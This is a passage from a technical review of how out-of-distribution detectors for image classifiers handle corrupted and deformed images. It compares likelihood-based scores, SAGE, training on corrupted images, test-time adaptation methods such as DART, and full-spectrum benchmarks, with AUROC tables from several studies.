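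CovariateFlow's average AUROC of 75% is well above the 63% that Kozyra and Reinert report for energy, their best classifier-based score on the same corruptions, though the two studies trained very different models. CovariateFlow's average rises with each severity level, from 66% at level 1 to 82% at level 5. But it detects blur no better than chance at level 1, with an AUROC of 50%, and its AUROC for JPEG compression never exceeds 49%.

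Even a two-sided score can dip as severity rises. Viviers and colleagues repeated their tests on 64 x 64 ImageNet pictures, where mild shot noise made images look slightly *too* probable to CovariateFlow:

| Shot noise, ImageNet pictures | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30% | 52% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| NSD | 50% | 38% | 67% | 87% | 96% |

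At level 2, the noisy ImageNet images had about the same likelihoods as clean ones, and NSD rated them as more normal. This is odd, since the same mild noise on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of nearly 100%. It may be because the prepared ImageNet files had also lost some sharpness in resizing or compression, which would offset the noise.

Sometimes a detector's scores change direction because of the corruption itself. On CIFAR-10-C's colour saturation, CovariateFlow's likelihood had AUROCs of 22%, 16%, 72%, 92% and 97% at severity levels 1 to 5, probably because the first two levels wash out the colours and the others exaggerate them.

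### Is the model wrong, or the score?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) criticizes the typicality explanation and attributes the reversal to the models' errors in estimating the density. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which out-of-distribution images matter. This limit applies to typicality too, which can't detect images whose likelihoods happen to be average.

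*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example of how a wrong model can cause the reversal. If we fit a single bell curve to data that form separate clusters, its peak can fall in the empty gap between them. Standard checks wouldn't reveal this error because they measure likelihood only on held-out images from the training source.

On the other side, *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) argues that likelihood fails when the training images have much higher entropy, meaning that they are more varied and less predictable, than the out-of-distribution ones. For images from a source $Q$, the average negative log-likelihood under a model $p_\theta$ is

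$$H(Q) + \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the source and the second term measures how badly the model fits it. In the bell-curve example, halving the contrast lowers the entropy by 2,129 nats and increases the mismatch from zero to 977. The sum falls by 1,152, so the images look more probable. The model there is exactly right, which means that estimation error can't be the only cause of such reversals.

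Estimation error is a more convincing explanation for house numbers than for washed-out or slightly blurred photographs. CIFAR-10 has no house-number class, so a perfect model should give pictures of house numbers very little density. But CIFAR-10 does contain misty and out-of-focus pictures, so a perfect model could well rate washed-out or slightly blurred photographs as highly probable. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) objects that the earlier explanations all assume this kind of overlap between normal and out-of-distribution images.

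Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the question is hard to settle by experiment. Detecting outliers successfully also doesn't prove that a model estimates density well. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some models give outliers lower likelihoods, but finds that their densities can still be inaccurate for those images.

### When the right direction depends on the anomaly

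Flipping a score's sign turns an AUROC below 50% into one above 50%, but deciding when to flip it requires knowing what kind of anomaly to expect. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs below 50% when the anomalies were new classes. They held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the anomaly, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, and tried three standard scores based on distance or local density. With raw pixels, an average of 43% of the held-out classes had an AUROC below 50%. With the codes of a variational autoencoder, an average of 50% of the classes did. On Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 3% with pixels and 23% with codes.

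Ascárate and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, about 76% of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space belonged to other classes, compared with 24% on Fashion-MNIST. Images from an unfamiliar class can therefore lie closer to the middle of the normal images than many normal images do. They argue that a stronger detector might raise AUROC on a particular held-out class without giving low scores a consistent meaning.

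Ascárate and colleagues did not test deformations, but CovariateFlow's likelihood shows the same kind of instability, with an average AUROC below 50% on 8 of the 19 corruptions. The argument against flipping the score's sign therefore applies to deformations too, because a user rarely knows in advance whether a camera will produce blur or noise.

The cause and the remedy differ from those for a held-out class. Deformations that remove detail or contrast usually raise the likelihood, while noise lowers it, so the direction of the shift is fairly predictable once we know the deformation. The shift can also be very large, which makes it easier to detect with a two-sided score. A held-out class that overlaps the normal ones may have neither higher nor lower likelihoods than they do, in which case making the score two-sided would help little.

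## Do combined scores, or training on deformed images, detect deformation better?

A blurred photograph can have a normal reconstruction error but get an abnormal confidence score from a classifier. A detector that combines several scores could therefore catch deformations that one score misses. Another approach is to include deformed images in the detector's training data so it learns to recognize deformation.

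### How SAGE combines three measures

Schreyer and colleagues tested SAGE (supervised autoencoder for generalizability estimation) on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. SAGE adds a small classifier to an autoencoder, and the classifier predicts the class from the same short code that the decoder uses to rebuild the image. The encoder, decoder and classifier all learn from clean images only. Because the classifier's only input is the code, training pushes images of the same class towards similar codes.

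For MNIST, the code is two numbers, so each digit can be plotted as a point on a plane. For CIFAR-10, the encoder is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the code has 16 numbers. Longer codes did not reduce the training loss further.

SAGE takes three measurements of each image:

1. The average distance from the image's code to the 100 nearest training codes.
2. The reconstruction error, averaged over the pixels.
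3. The classifier's MSP after temperature scaling, as a negative logarithm, so that a larger value means less confidence.

These have no common scale, so SAGE converts each one to an exceedance probability, the share of training images with a larger value:

$$E_i(x) = P(X_i > x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the image's value on measure $i$, and $X_i$ is the value for a randomly chosen training image. The final score is the geometric mean of the three:

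$$\text{SAGE}(x) = (E_1 E_2 E_3)^{1/3}.$$

A *low* SAGE score means an abnormal image, the reverse of the other scores described so far.

The SAGE score is a geometric mean, so one very unusual measurement is enough to make it low. Suppose 40% of training images lie further from their neighbours than a test image does, 50% get less confident predictions, and only 0.1% have a larger reconstruction error. The SAGE score is then $(0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.001)^{1/3} = 0.058$, while the ordinary average would be 0.30.

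The score also falls to zero if an image is more extreme than every training image on any one measure, because the exceedance probability for that measure is then zero. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the smallest probability above zero is 1/60,000. With the other two measures at 0.5, this gives a score of 0.016, and the next lower score is zero. Once an image scores zero, deforming it further can't lower the score, so SAGE can't rank images that have reached zero.

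### How well SAGE separates clean and deformed digits

Schreyer and colleagues applied eight transformations to 8,000 MNIST test digits and ten to the same number of CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Transformation | Strength | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | One setting | Both |
| Vertical flip | One setting | Both |
| Pixel inversion | One setting | Both |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 2, in a 5 x 5 pixel window | Both |
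| Gaussian noise, low | σ = 0.2 | Both |
| Gaussian noise, high | σ = 0.8 | Both |
| Elastic stretching, low | α = 50 | Both |
| Elastic stretching, high | α = 200 | Both |
| Solarize (inverts bright pixels) | Threshold 0.75 | CIFAR-10 |
| Posterize (keeps only a few shades) | 2 bits per colour | CIFAR-10 |

On MNIST, the mean SAGE score was 0.444 for training digits, 0.441 for clean test digits and 0.075 for deformed ones. Most deformed digits scored at or near zero, and pixel inversion and heavy noise gave the lowest scores. Digits with low elastic stretching were common only in about the top tenth of the deformed scores, so SAGE rated many of them as fairly normal. High elastic stretching moved digits much further from the training codes.

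On CIFAR-10, the more severe versions also scored lower, and mirrored photographs scored much like clean ones.

Flipping is less harmless for digits. Schreyer and colleagues sorted flipped digits into three groups. A flipped 0, 1 or 8 still looks like the same digit, as does a 3 flipped top to bottom. A flipped 4, 6, 7 or 9 becomes unreadable, as does a mirrored 3. A flipped 2 or 5 is an "imposter", which looks like a different digit. SAGE can't identify imposters as deformed, because their codes, reconstructions and confidence can all be typical of the digit they resemble. Schreyer and colleagues found no imposters in their CIFAR-10 images and expect them to be rare in more complex pictures.

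They report leaving the imposters out, but the figure showing the separation lists 64,000 deformed digits, the full count of eight transformations times 8,000 digits, so it is unclear whether the mean of 0.075 includes the imposters. Flipped 2s and 5s make up about 5% of the full set. If they are included and score like ordinary digits, removing them would lower the mean only slightly, to about 0.056.

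Leaving out imposters is reasonable in a test for abnormal images. But the deformed set kept the flipped 0s and 8s, which look like ordinary digits too, and these probably made the separation look slightly worse.

### When one measure fails

Two of Schreyer and colleagues' examples show the advantage of combining measures. Blurring CIFAR-10 photographs lowered their reconstruction error below that of the original training images, but it also moved their codes further from the training codes and made the classifier's predictions less confident, which was enough to lower their combined scores. The second example used colour noise whose pixel values had not been normalised (shifted and rescaled to suit the network). The classifier's predictions for these images were completely confident, but their codes were far from the training codes and the decoder couldn't reconstruct them.

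SAGE still counts low reconstruction error as evidence that an image is normal. Suppose a blurred photograph has exceedance probabilities of 0.05 for distance, 0.05 for confidence and 0.95 for reconstruction error. Its score is 0.133, compared with 0.108 if the reconstruction error were typical, so the misleadingly low reconstruction error makes the image look slightly more normal.

A two-sided version would also treat unusually low reconstruction error as suspicious, as the normalized score distance does with likelihood. One way is to replace $E$ with $2\min(E, 1-E)$, which is small when $E$ is near 0 or 1. The blurred photograph's $E$ of 0.95 then becomes 0.10, and its score falls to 0.063. This version might also flag very simple clean images, so it would need testing.

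### Are the three measures independent?

Schreyer and colleagues call the three measures "distinct and independent phenomena" and support this with a table of Pearson correlations. But Pearson correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so even a correlation of zero wouldn't prove independence. Schreyer (2025) includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Generalization of Machine Learning Models for Oncology Informatics*, and softens the wording to "largely independent".

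The published scores allow another check, which neither work reports. By construction, each exceedance probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the training images. If the three are independent, the mean score is

$$\left(\int_0^1 u^{1/3}\,du\right)^3 = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 0.42.$$

A score falls below 0.1 when the product of the three probabilities is below $t = 0.001$. Under independence, the chance of this is

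$$t\left(1 + L + \tfrac{L^2}{2}\right), \qquad L = \log(1/t) \approx 6.91,$$

which is 3.2%. If the measures instead rank all images identically, the three probabilities are equal and the score is the same as any one of them. The mean is then 0.50, and 10% of images score below 0.1.

| Training digits | Independent | Reported | Completely dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.444 | 0.50 |
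| Share below 0.1 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

Schreyer and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 keeps 93.7% of the training digits, and the reported share comes from this finding. Both reported values lie between the two extremes. With 60,000 digits, chance would typically shift the mean by only about 0.001, so the measures are clearly not fully independent. But they are far from interchangeable, and "largely independent" seems a fair description.

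Some dependence between the measures doesn't undermine the method. The measures need to fail on different deformations to compensate for each other, but these figures come from clean training digits. Measures that broadly agree on clean digits could still disagree on blurred ones.

The calculation also shows that a SAGE score is not a probability. On MNIST, 6.3% of training images are at least as abnormal as an image that scores 0.1, rather than 10%. Anyone who wants a particular false-alarm rate should therefore choose the threshold from the scores of held-out clean images.

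### Does SAGE track severity?

Schreyer and colleagues describe the score as "robust to transformations of increasing severity". The evidence for this is limited because only noise and elastic stretching have more than one strength, and each has two. Two strengths can show that a score falls from the mild version to the severe one, but not whether it falls steadily or levels off in between.

The two noise settings are also very strong. If they use the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the "low" setting is twice the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The results are therefore weak evidence about faint noise, which is harder to detect. At the stronger setting, many scores reach their minimum of zero, so even more noise might not have lowered them. A better test would use several strengths below σ = 0.2 and count how often each image's score moves in the wrong direction.

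We also have no evidence yet that SAGE detects deformation better than simpler methods such as energy, nearest neighbours or the normalized score distance, though I think it is a plausible way to combine scores. The study gives mean scores and plots, but no AUROC for separating clean from deformed images. When Schreyer and colleagues used SAGE to filter images for another classifier, it did better than any of its three components, but this tested the classifier's accuracy, not detection. The thesis states that the work doesn't compare SAGE with leading methods for estimating uncertainty, or test how well it sorts images into in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

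### Learning from blurred, rotated and noisy digits

SAGE combines its measures by a rule fixed in advance. The abnormality module, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, learns from examples how to combine its inputs. They trained a classifier and a decoder together on normal data, froze both, and then trained a few extra layers to tell clean examples from distorted ones. These layers use the classifier's probabilities and the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, so they draw on some of the same information as SAGE.

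For MNIST, the distorted examples were training digits with blur, rotation or added Gaussian noise. Average AUROC, rounded to the nearest whole number, rose from 93% for MSP to 100% for the module. But the test images were letters, characters from other alphabets, grey CIFAR-10 photographs and pure noise. None were deformed digits, so the result doesn't show whether the module detects an unfamiliar deformation, or even a familiar one on new digits.

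Hendrycks and Gimpel tested unfamiliar distortions on speech. They trained the module on recordings with artificial white, pink and brown noise, then tested it on speech mixed with real background sounds from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. Averaged over eight such backgrounds, AUROC was 98% for the module and 80% for MSP. The background sounds raised the speech classifier's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so MSP gave little indication that the input had changed.

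This is good evidence that a detector can generalise from artificial noise to real noise. It is weaker evidence that a detector trained on noise would recognise rotation, because all the training and test distortions consisted of added sound.

### Are mildly corrupted images normal or abnormal?

Labelling every deformed training image "abnormal" ignores the fact that many mildly deformed images are still easy to recognise. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, measured the effect of this choice. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with and without the 15 main corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, at all five levels. They then tested how often each network accepted images from other collections:

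| Treatment of corrupted training images | Classification accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 79.2% | 77% |
| Normal images with their usual labels | 72.5% | 55% |
| Outliers belonging to no class | 76.6% | 15% |

Treating corrupted images as outliers greatly improved detection but made the classifier less accurate on clean images. Techapanurak and colleagues took this as a sign that only some corrupted images should be treated as outliers.

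Their solution is to give corrupted images intermediate labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and level, corrupt all the training images and measure the network's accuracy, $a$.
3. Give images with that corruption a target probability of $a$ for the correct class, and divide the remaining $1-a$ equally among the other classes.
4. Train a new network on a mix of clean and corrupted images, about a fifth of them corrupted, and use its entropy as the OOD score.

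Suppose the first network classifies 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at some level of blur. The second network learns to assign those blurred images a probability of 55% for the correct class and 5% for each of the other nine. The entropy of that target is 1.68, compared with zero for a clean image and 2.30 for an image equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes.

If the training works, entropy should rise as accuracy falls. It should barely change under a corruption such as mild brightening, which hardly affects accuracy and so has a target close to that of a clean image. The method therefore teaches a network to flag *harmful* deformation and largely ignore the rest. One drawback is that every image with the same corruption and severity level gets the same target, even if the corruption ruins one photograph and leaves another easy to recognise.

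Techapanurak and colleagues tested only on other image collections, so they didn't measure whether entropy rises with severity. CIFAR-10-C would no longer be a fair test of unfamiliar deformations, because the network has trained on its 15 main corruptions. Rotation or a stroke deformation from Morpho-MNIST would be a better test.

On those other collections, average AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network rose from 91.0% to 97.8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 86.5% to 85.6%, and from 89.5% to 86.1% with a second type of network, although FPR95 improved in both cases.

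The choice of training corruption also made a large difference. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the ordinary network had an FPR95 of 75%. Training on elastic stretching alone reduced it to 22%, and on JPEG compression alone to 37%, but training on impulse noise alone left it at 74%. Training on all 15 corruptions reduced it to 14%. Training on one kind of deformation may therefore barely help a network detect other kinds of unusual images. Elastic stretching and JPEG compression may have helped because many of the outside pictures had been resized, which leaves traces in the pixels, though Techapanurak and colleagues did not test this.

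### Ignoring the content and keeping the damage

Classifiers learn to ignore changes that don't affect the label, so any score that uses their features can miss deformation. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead train features to respond to damage and ignore what the picture shows. They worked with networks that locate and name objects, and with everyday photographs from COCO, which are much larger than CIFAR-10's images.

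Their method adds a small branch to such a network. The branch takes features from several layers and turns them into a list of numbers $z$, scaled to length one. During training, two *different* photographs go through the same random sequence of operations, such as blur followed by compression. The loss for this pair is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_A, z_B)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_A, z_k)/\tau}},$$

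where $z_A$ and $z_B$ come from the two photographs, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss focuses on the closest ones. Lowering the loss moves $z_A$ and $z_B$ together and pushes images with other kinds of damage away. Because the two photographs show different things, the branch can't match them by content.

The OOD score is the distance from a prototype $\mu$, a running average of $z$ over clean training photographs:

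$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^\top \mu.$$

Becker and colleagues tested this with a mix of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption types across the photographs. The table gives AUROC for separating clean photographs from corrupted ones. The second row shows an ordinary classifier trained to tell clean from damaged images, using the same features and training damage. The last two rows use features from a network with no such training.

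| Score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' method | 88.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Clean-or-damaged classifier | 85.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| Distance from average clean features | 63.6% | 68.2% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9% | 70.5% | 72.1% | 76.3% | 78.9% |

Most of the gain at level 1 comes from training on damaged images, even with a simple method. The simple classifier accounts for 22 of the 25 points between the third row and the first. The more elaborate training adds the other three points at level 1 and seven points at level 5. With a threshold that accepts 95% of clean photographs, Becker and colleagues' method still missed 26% of the corrupted ones at level 1 and 9% at level 5.

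Training the whole network for this task made it much worse at finding objects, as we would expect if one task requires sensitivity to image damage and the other requires ignoring it. Becker and colleagues therefore kept the branch separate, which preserved the network's accuracy and added less than a millisecond per image.

### How unfamiliar were the test corruptions?

Becker and colleagues trained and tested on sets of operations that overlap heavily, though they are not identical. Both sets include blur, several kinds of noise, JPEG compression, pixelation and changes in brightness. The AUROC of 99.9% on Gaussian noise is therefore a result on a familiar kind of deformation.

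Snow, frost and spatter are closer to a real test because the standard training included little like them. At level 1, AUROC was 83% for snow, 88% for frost and only 55% for spatter. By level 5, it was 99%, 95% and nearly 100%. The method can detect some unfamiliar corruptions when they are strong, but it is less reliable when they are mild.

Results on real weather were weaker still. AUROC was 65% for heavy rain in one collection of driving scenes and 69% for heavy snow in another. Training that included artificial weather, a closer imitation of the expected deformation, raised AUROC to 89% for rain but only to 72% for snow.

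These results also show that a detector can separate damaged images from clean ones almost perfectly and still rank the damaged images incorrectly by severity. Becker and colleagues calculated the average score at each severity level for each corruption. The average rose at every step for 17 of the 24 kinds of damage from the family they used in training, but for only five of the 19 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. For Gaussian noise, the rank correlation between level and average score was -0.9, so the score mostly fell as the noise got stronger, while AUROC stayed at 99.9%.

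The training may contribute to this. The two photographs in a matched pair go through the same operations, but the strengths can differ, so the loss partly trains the branch to ignore severity.

The range of strengths also matters. For impulse noise from the training family, the mildest level had an AUROC of 80%, and the average score rose at every step. For the benchmark's impulse noise, even the mildest level had an AUROC of nearly 100%, and the rank correlation was again -0.9. Noise that strong already puts an image far from the clean prototype, and adding more may change the direction of $z$ without moving it further away. SAGE has a similar limit because its score can't go below zero. Either score could work well for deciding whether to reject an image but poorly for deciding which of two badly damaged images is worse.

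## Can detectors still recognise new classes when images are deformed?

Becker and colleagues designed their method to flag damaged photographs regardless of what they show. Often, though, we want a detector that flags an unfamiliar object but accepts a slightly blurred photograph of a familiar one. This is harder than recognising new classes in clean images, because deformation usually raises the OOD scores of known classes too. Whether that is a fault depends on the detector's purpose, which researchers disagree about.

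### What should a detector flag?

Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag only new classes. Their best argument is that the task determines what is abnormal. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is abnormal for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises objects should still recognise the bed. A classifier that became less certain because of the kitchen would be biased. Similarly, a tool that identifies wildlife in photographs should refer a new species to an expert, but not a known species photographed with a new phone.

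The main drawback of this rule is that it relies on the classifier to handle every deformation. Level 3 Gaussian noise cut the accuracy of one strong CIFAR-10 classifier from 95% to 54%, but a detector that accepted all those noisy photographs would still get a perfect score under the rule.

The opposite view is that a detector should flag any departure from the usual conditions. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, argue that any kind of shift can affect safety, and that raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, describe a satellite sensor that degrades and a farm monitoring system whose new sensors record extra wavelengths. An operator would want to know about either, even before accuracy drops. But this rule produces many unnecessary alarms. The same CIFAR-10 classifier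 was still 91% accurate under level 3 fog, and people who get an alarm for every foggy picture will probably start to ignore the alarms.

Averly and Chao's rule, which flags an image only if the deployed model gets it wrong, comes closest to what users care about. But retraining the model changes which images should be flagged, so two detectors running on different models are tested against different labels. The rule also gives different labels to images with the same damage. With level 3 noise, about half the photographs would count as normal and half as abnormal, and the detector would have to predict which.

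### How noise causes false alarms

Full-spectrum evaluation applies the first rule. Zhang and colleagues describe an in-distribution test set that includes clean and altered images of known classes, all of which the detector has to separate from images of new classes.

Here is an invented example with four images of each kind:

| | Clean scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.55, 0.65 |
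| New classes | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 |

With clean images, a threshold of 0.45 flags all the new classes and none of the known ones. The same threshold flags three of the four noisy images of known classes. Full-spectrum evaluation compares the clean images of new classes with all eight known-class images, clean and noisy, so the false-alarm rate is 3 in 8. AUROC changes less, falling from 100% to 91%, because half of the known-class images are still clean.

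Noise is much less of a problem if it affects every image, including those from new classes. AUROC among the noisy images is 94%, and raising the threshold to 0.58 catches all four new classes with one false alarm. But if clean and noisy images are mixed, the higher threshold misses the clean new-class image, which scores 0.5.

### Losses in full-spectrum tests

Guglielmo and Masana report full-spectrum results for ImageNet with five collections of new classes. These are the averages for a ResNet-50. FPR95 here is the share of known-class images wrongly flagged.

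| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, full-spectrum | FPR95, clean | FPR95, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82% | 68% | 57% | 72% |
| Energy | 84% | 67% | 50% | 69% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83% | 66% | 49% | 67% |
| GradNorm | 83% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Guglielmo and Masana's method | 87% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| ASH-S | 90% | 76% | 35% | 57% |

GradNorm takes the gap between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform guess, and uses the size of that gap's gradient as its score. It is slightly worse than energy on clean images but eight points better in the full-spectrum test, so the ranking of detectors on clean images doesn't reliably predict their ranking in the full-spectrum test.

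The losses are worst for new classes that resemble the known ones. On SSB-hard, a collection of other ImageNet categories, energy's AUROC falls from 72% to 53%. The 53% still includes clean known-class photographs, so AUROC on the altered photographs alone must be lower. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version, energy's average AUROC falls from 88% to 59%, and its AUROC on SSB-hard is 48%, which means that known classes look slightly more abnormal overall than new ones.

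Zhang and colleagues found that training on altered copies of images improved detection in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests. This makes sense under the first rule, because if a network gives a blurred photo of a dog the same features as a clean one, the blur won't cause a false alarm.

These results are all from ImageNet. Guglielmo and Masana used CIFAR-10-C only to check classification accuracy, which their method and the competing methods left almost unchanged on average.

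### When the new classes are corrupted too

In full-spectrum tests, only the known classes are deformed. A dirty lens would affect everything in front of the camera, and Lee and colleagues tested that case in their 2026 study of dual prototypes. They applied the 15 main corruptions at level 5 to both known and new classes, with ImageNet and then CIFAR-100 as the known data. The table gives average AUROC over five collections of new classes:

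| Detector | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87% | 73% | 75% | 62% |
| Energy | 86% | 76% | 77% | 64% |
| ODIN | 82% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76% | 38% | 81% | 65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 81% | 26% | 70% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 90% | 62% | 76% | 63% |
| OODD | 87% | 74% | 92% | 84% |
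| DART | 96% | 89% | 90% | 78% |

The last two rows are detectors that adapt during the test. Most of the others lose 10 points or more of AUROC. Raising all the scores equally would leave AUROC unchanged, so corruption does more than that. MSP and energy lost 13 or 14 points even though the CIFAR-100 classifier was trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image to make networks more robust.

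On ImageNet, the two plain distance scores fall well below 50%, so corrupted known classes usually look *more* abnormal than corrupted new ones. Both scores measure distance from clean training images, which Lee and colleagues suggest no longer match the test images once those are all corrupted. Feature size may also contribute, because normalising the features raises Mahalanobis from 26% to 62%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score already uses normalised features and still falls well below 50%. Neither score falls below 50% on CIFAR-100, the closest of these tests to CIFAR-10.

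### What adapting during the test recovers

DART, which is Lee and colleagues' own method, replaces the fixed reference with two averages that it updates as images arrive. It needs no labels or training images, and it doesn't change the classifier:

1. Split the first batch into likely known and likely new images using MSP, with an automatic threshold that puts the two groups' scores as far apart as possible.
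2. Average the features in each group to get a "known" prototype and a "new" prototype.
3. Score each image in the next batch by its relative distance from the two prototypes.
4. Split that batch using the new scores, leave out images that lie too far from their own group's prototype, and move each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average.

If $d_K$ and $d_N$ are an image's distances from the known and new prototypes, its OOD score is

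$$\frac{d_K}{d_K + d_N}.$$

An image at distances 2 and 6 from the two prototypes scores 0.25, and one at distances 6 and 2 scores 0.75. If noise moves all the features in the same direction, the prototypes move with them, and the scores stay much the same. DART averages the scores from several layers because different corruptions disrupt different layers. Every few batches, it also uses MSP to check whether the prototypes have swapped places, as they did under shot noise.

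On corrupted ImageNet, DART's AUROC is 89%, nine points above ODIN, the best non-adaptive detector. On corrupted CIFAR-100, DART reaches 78%, while the non-adaptive detectors reach at most 68%. OODD, which compares test images with stored training features and with an updated store of features from images likely to belong to new classes, reaches 84% on corrupted CIFAR-100. Adaptation therefore recovers a good part of the loss, but both methods still score well below their results on clean CIFAR-100.

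The main test suits DART because half of every batch consists of new classes, usually from a single collection. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% of images are new, provided that the prototypes start in good positions. When they mixed all five collections of new classes, its AUROC on ImageNet fell to 68%. DART did better when each batch contained both clean images and images with Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 94% compared with 77% for energy.

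DART's average also obscures one poor result. On four of the ImageNet collections, which show scenes, plants and animals, or textures, its AUROC under corruption is at least 93%. On ImageNet-O, whose pictures are about as visually complex as ImageNet's, its AUROC is 67%, only three points better than the energy score's. DART may be detecting differences between photo collections more than differences between known and new classes.

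### New classes or new photo collections?

Ahmed and Courville showed how easy it is to tell photo datasets apart. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, without a neural network. On four of five standard outside datasets, the mixture's average precision (the usual estimate of AUPR) was between 97% and 99.8%. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the anomaly, its average precision was 11% when averaged over the classes, where chance is about 10%.

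A trained classifier detected the held-out classes better, but still poorly. MSP averaged 35%, ranging from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. Also training the network to predict rotation raised the average to 40%. Hiding a random square of each training image slightly improved classification accuracy but slightly worsened detection, so a more accurate classifier isn't always better at recognising new classes.

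Average precision was already low on these held-out images, even though none of them were deformed. A convincing test of detection under corruption would apply CIFAR-10-C's corruptions to both the known classes and the held-out one. The images would then come from the same collection, have the same corruptions, and differ only in class.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues generated two kinds of test images for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. "Shifted" images look different from the training images but keep their class, while "near" images look similar but belong to no known class. They measured visual distance with a separate network's features and used disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers as a sign of an unfamiliar class. They then trained the image generators with two extra goals, which were to increase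 visual distance and keep disagreement low for shifted images, and the reverse for near images.

On all four data sets, strong detectors consistently did worse on the generated images than on standard tests. One detector, a vision transformer, separates CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC above 99.5%, so that standard test leaves almost no room for improvement. Models that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on the standard ones, which suggests that standard tests overstate how good detectors are but still rank them in roughly the right order.

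The generated images aren't a neutral test, because disagreement among classifiers determines which ones count as near. Mukhoti and colleagues also discarded images with very high disagreement, which removed some of the easiest cases for any detector that uses an ensemble.

### Five kinds of shift

Doing well on new classes doesn't guarantee doing well on other shifts. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD, an ImageNet benchmark with twelve data sets covering five kinds of shift. The corruptions are defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, all at level 5. The adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, the synthetic ones come from image generators, and the last group shows two known objects at once. These are AUROCs for a vision transformer, always against ordinary ImageNet photographs:

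| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91% | 58% | 65% | 79% | 72% |
| Energy | 96% | 60% | 66% | 84% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97% | 75% | 69% | 83% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89% | 86% | 72% | 96% | 26% |
| Combined scores | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 73% |

Using all layers makes Mahalanobis distance much better at detecting corruption, but pictures of two objects then score as more normal than ordinary photographs. For the method in the last row, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined existing scores by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores of normal images, then flagged images whose combination of scores was improbable. Unlike SAGE, this method can flag a score for being unusually low as well as high. It averaged 84% over the five shifts, compared with 78% for the best single score. On a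 ResNet-50, the best version led by only two points.

The ResNet-50 results also help explain the losses in full-spectrum tests. Energy's AUROC on that network was 91% for corruptions but only 74% for new classes. Such a score will often rate a badly corrupted dog as more abnormal than a clean picture of an unknown animal. On Kozyra and Reinert's CIFAR-10 network, energy detected images from other datasets better than corruptions, but their corruptions were not all at the highest severity. Mild corruption is harder to detect, so it should also cause fewer false alarms about known classes.

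### When a classifier discards the domain

Training can also make a classifier's scores poor at detecting images that are nothing like the training set. Yang and colleagues studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. Their theorem treats training as a search for features $z$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

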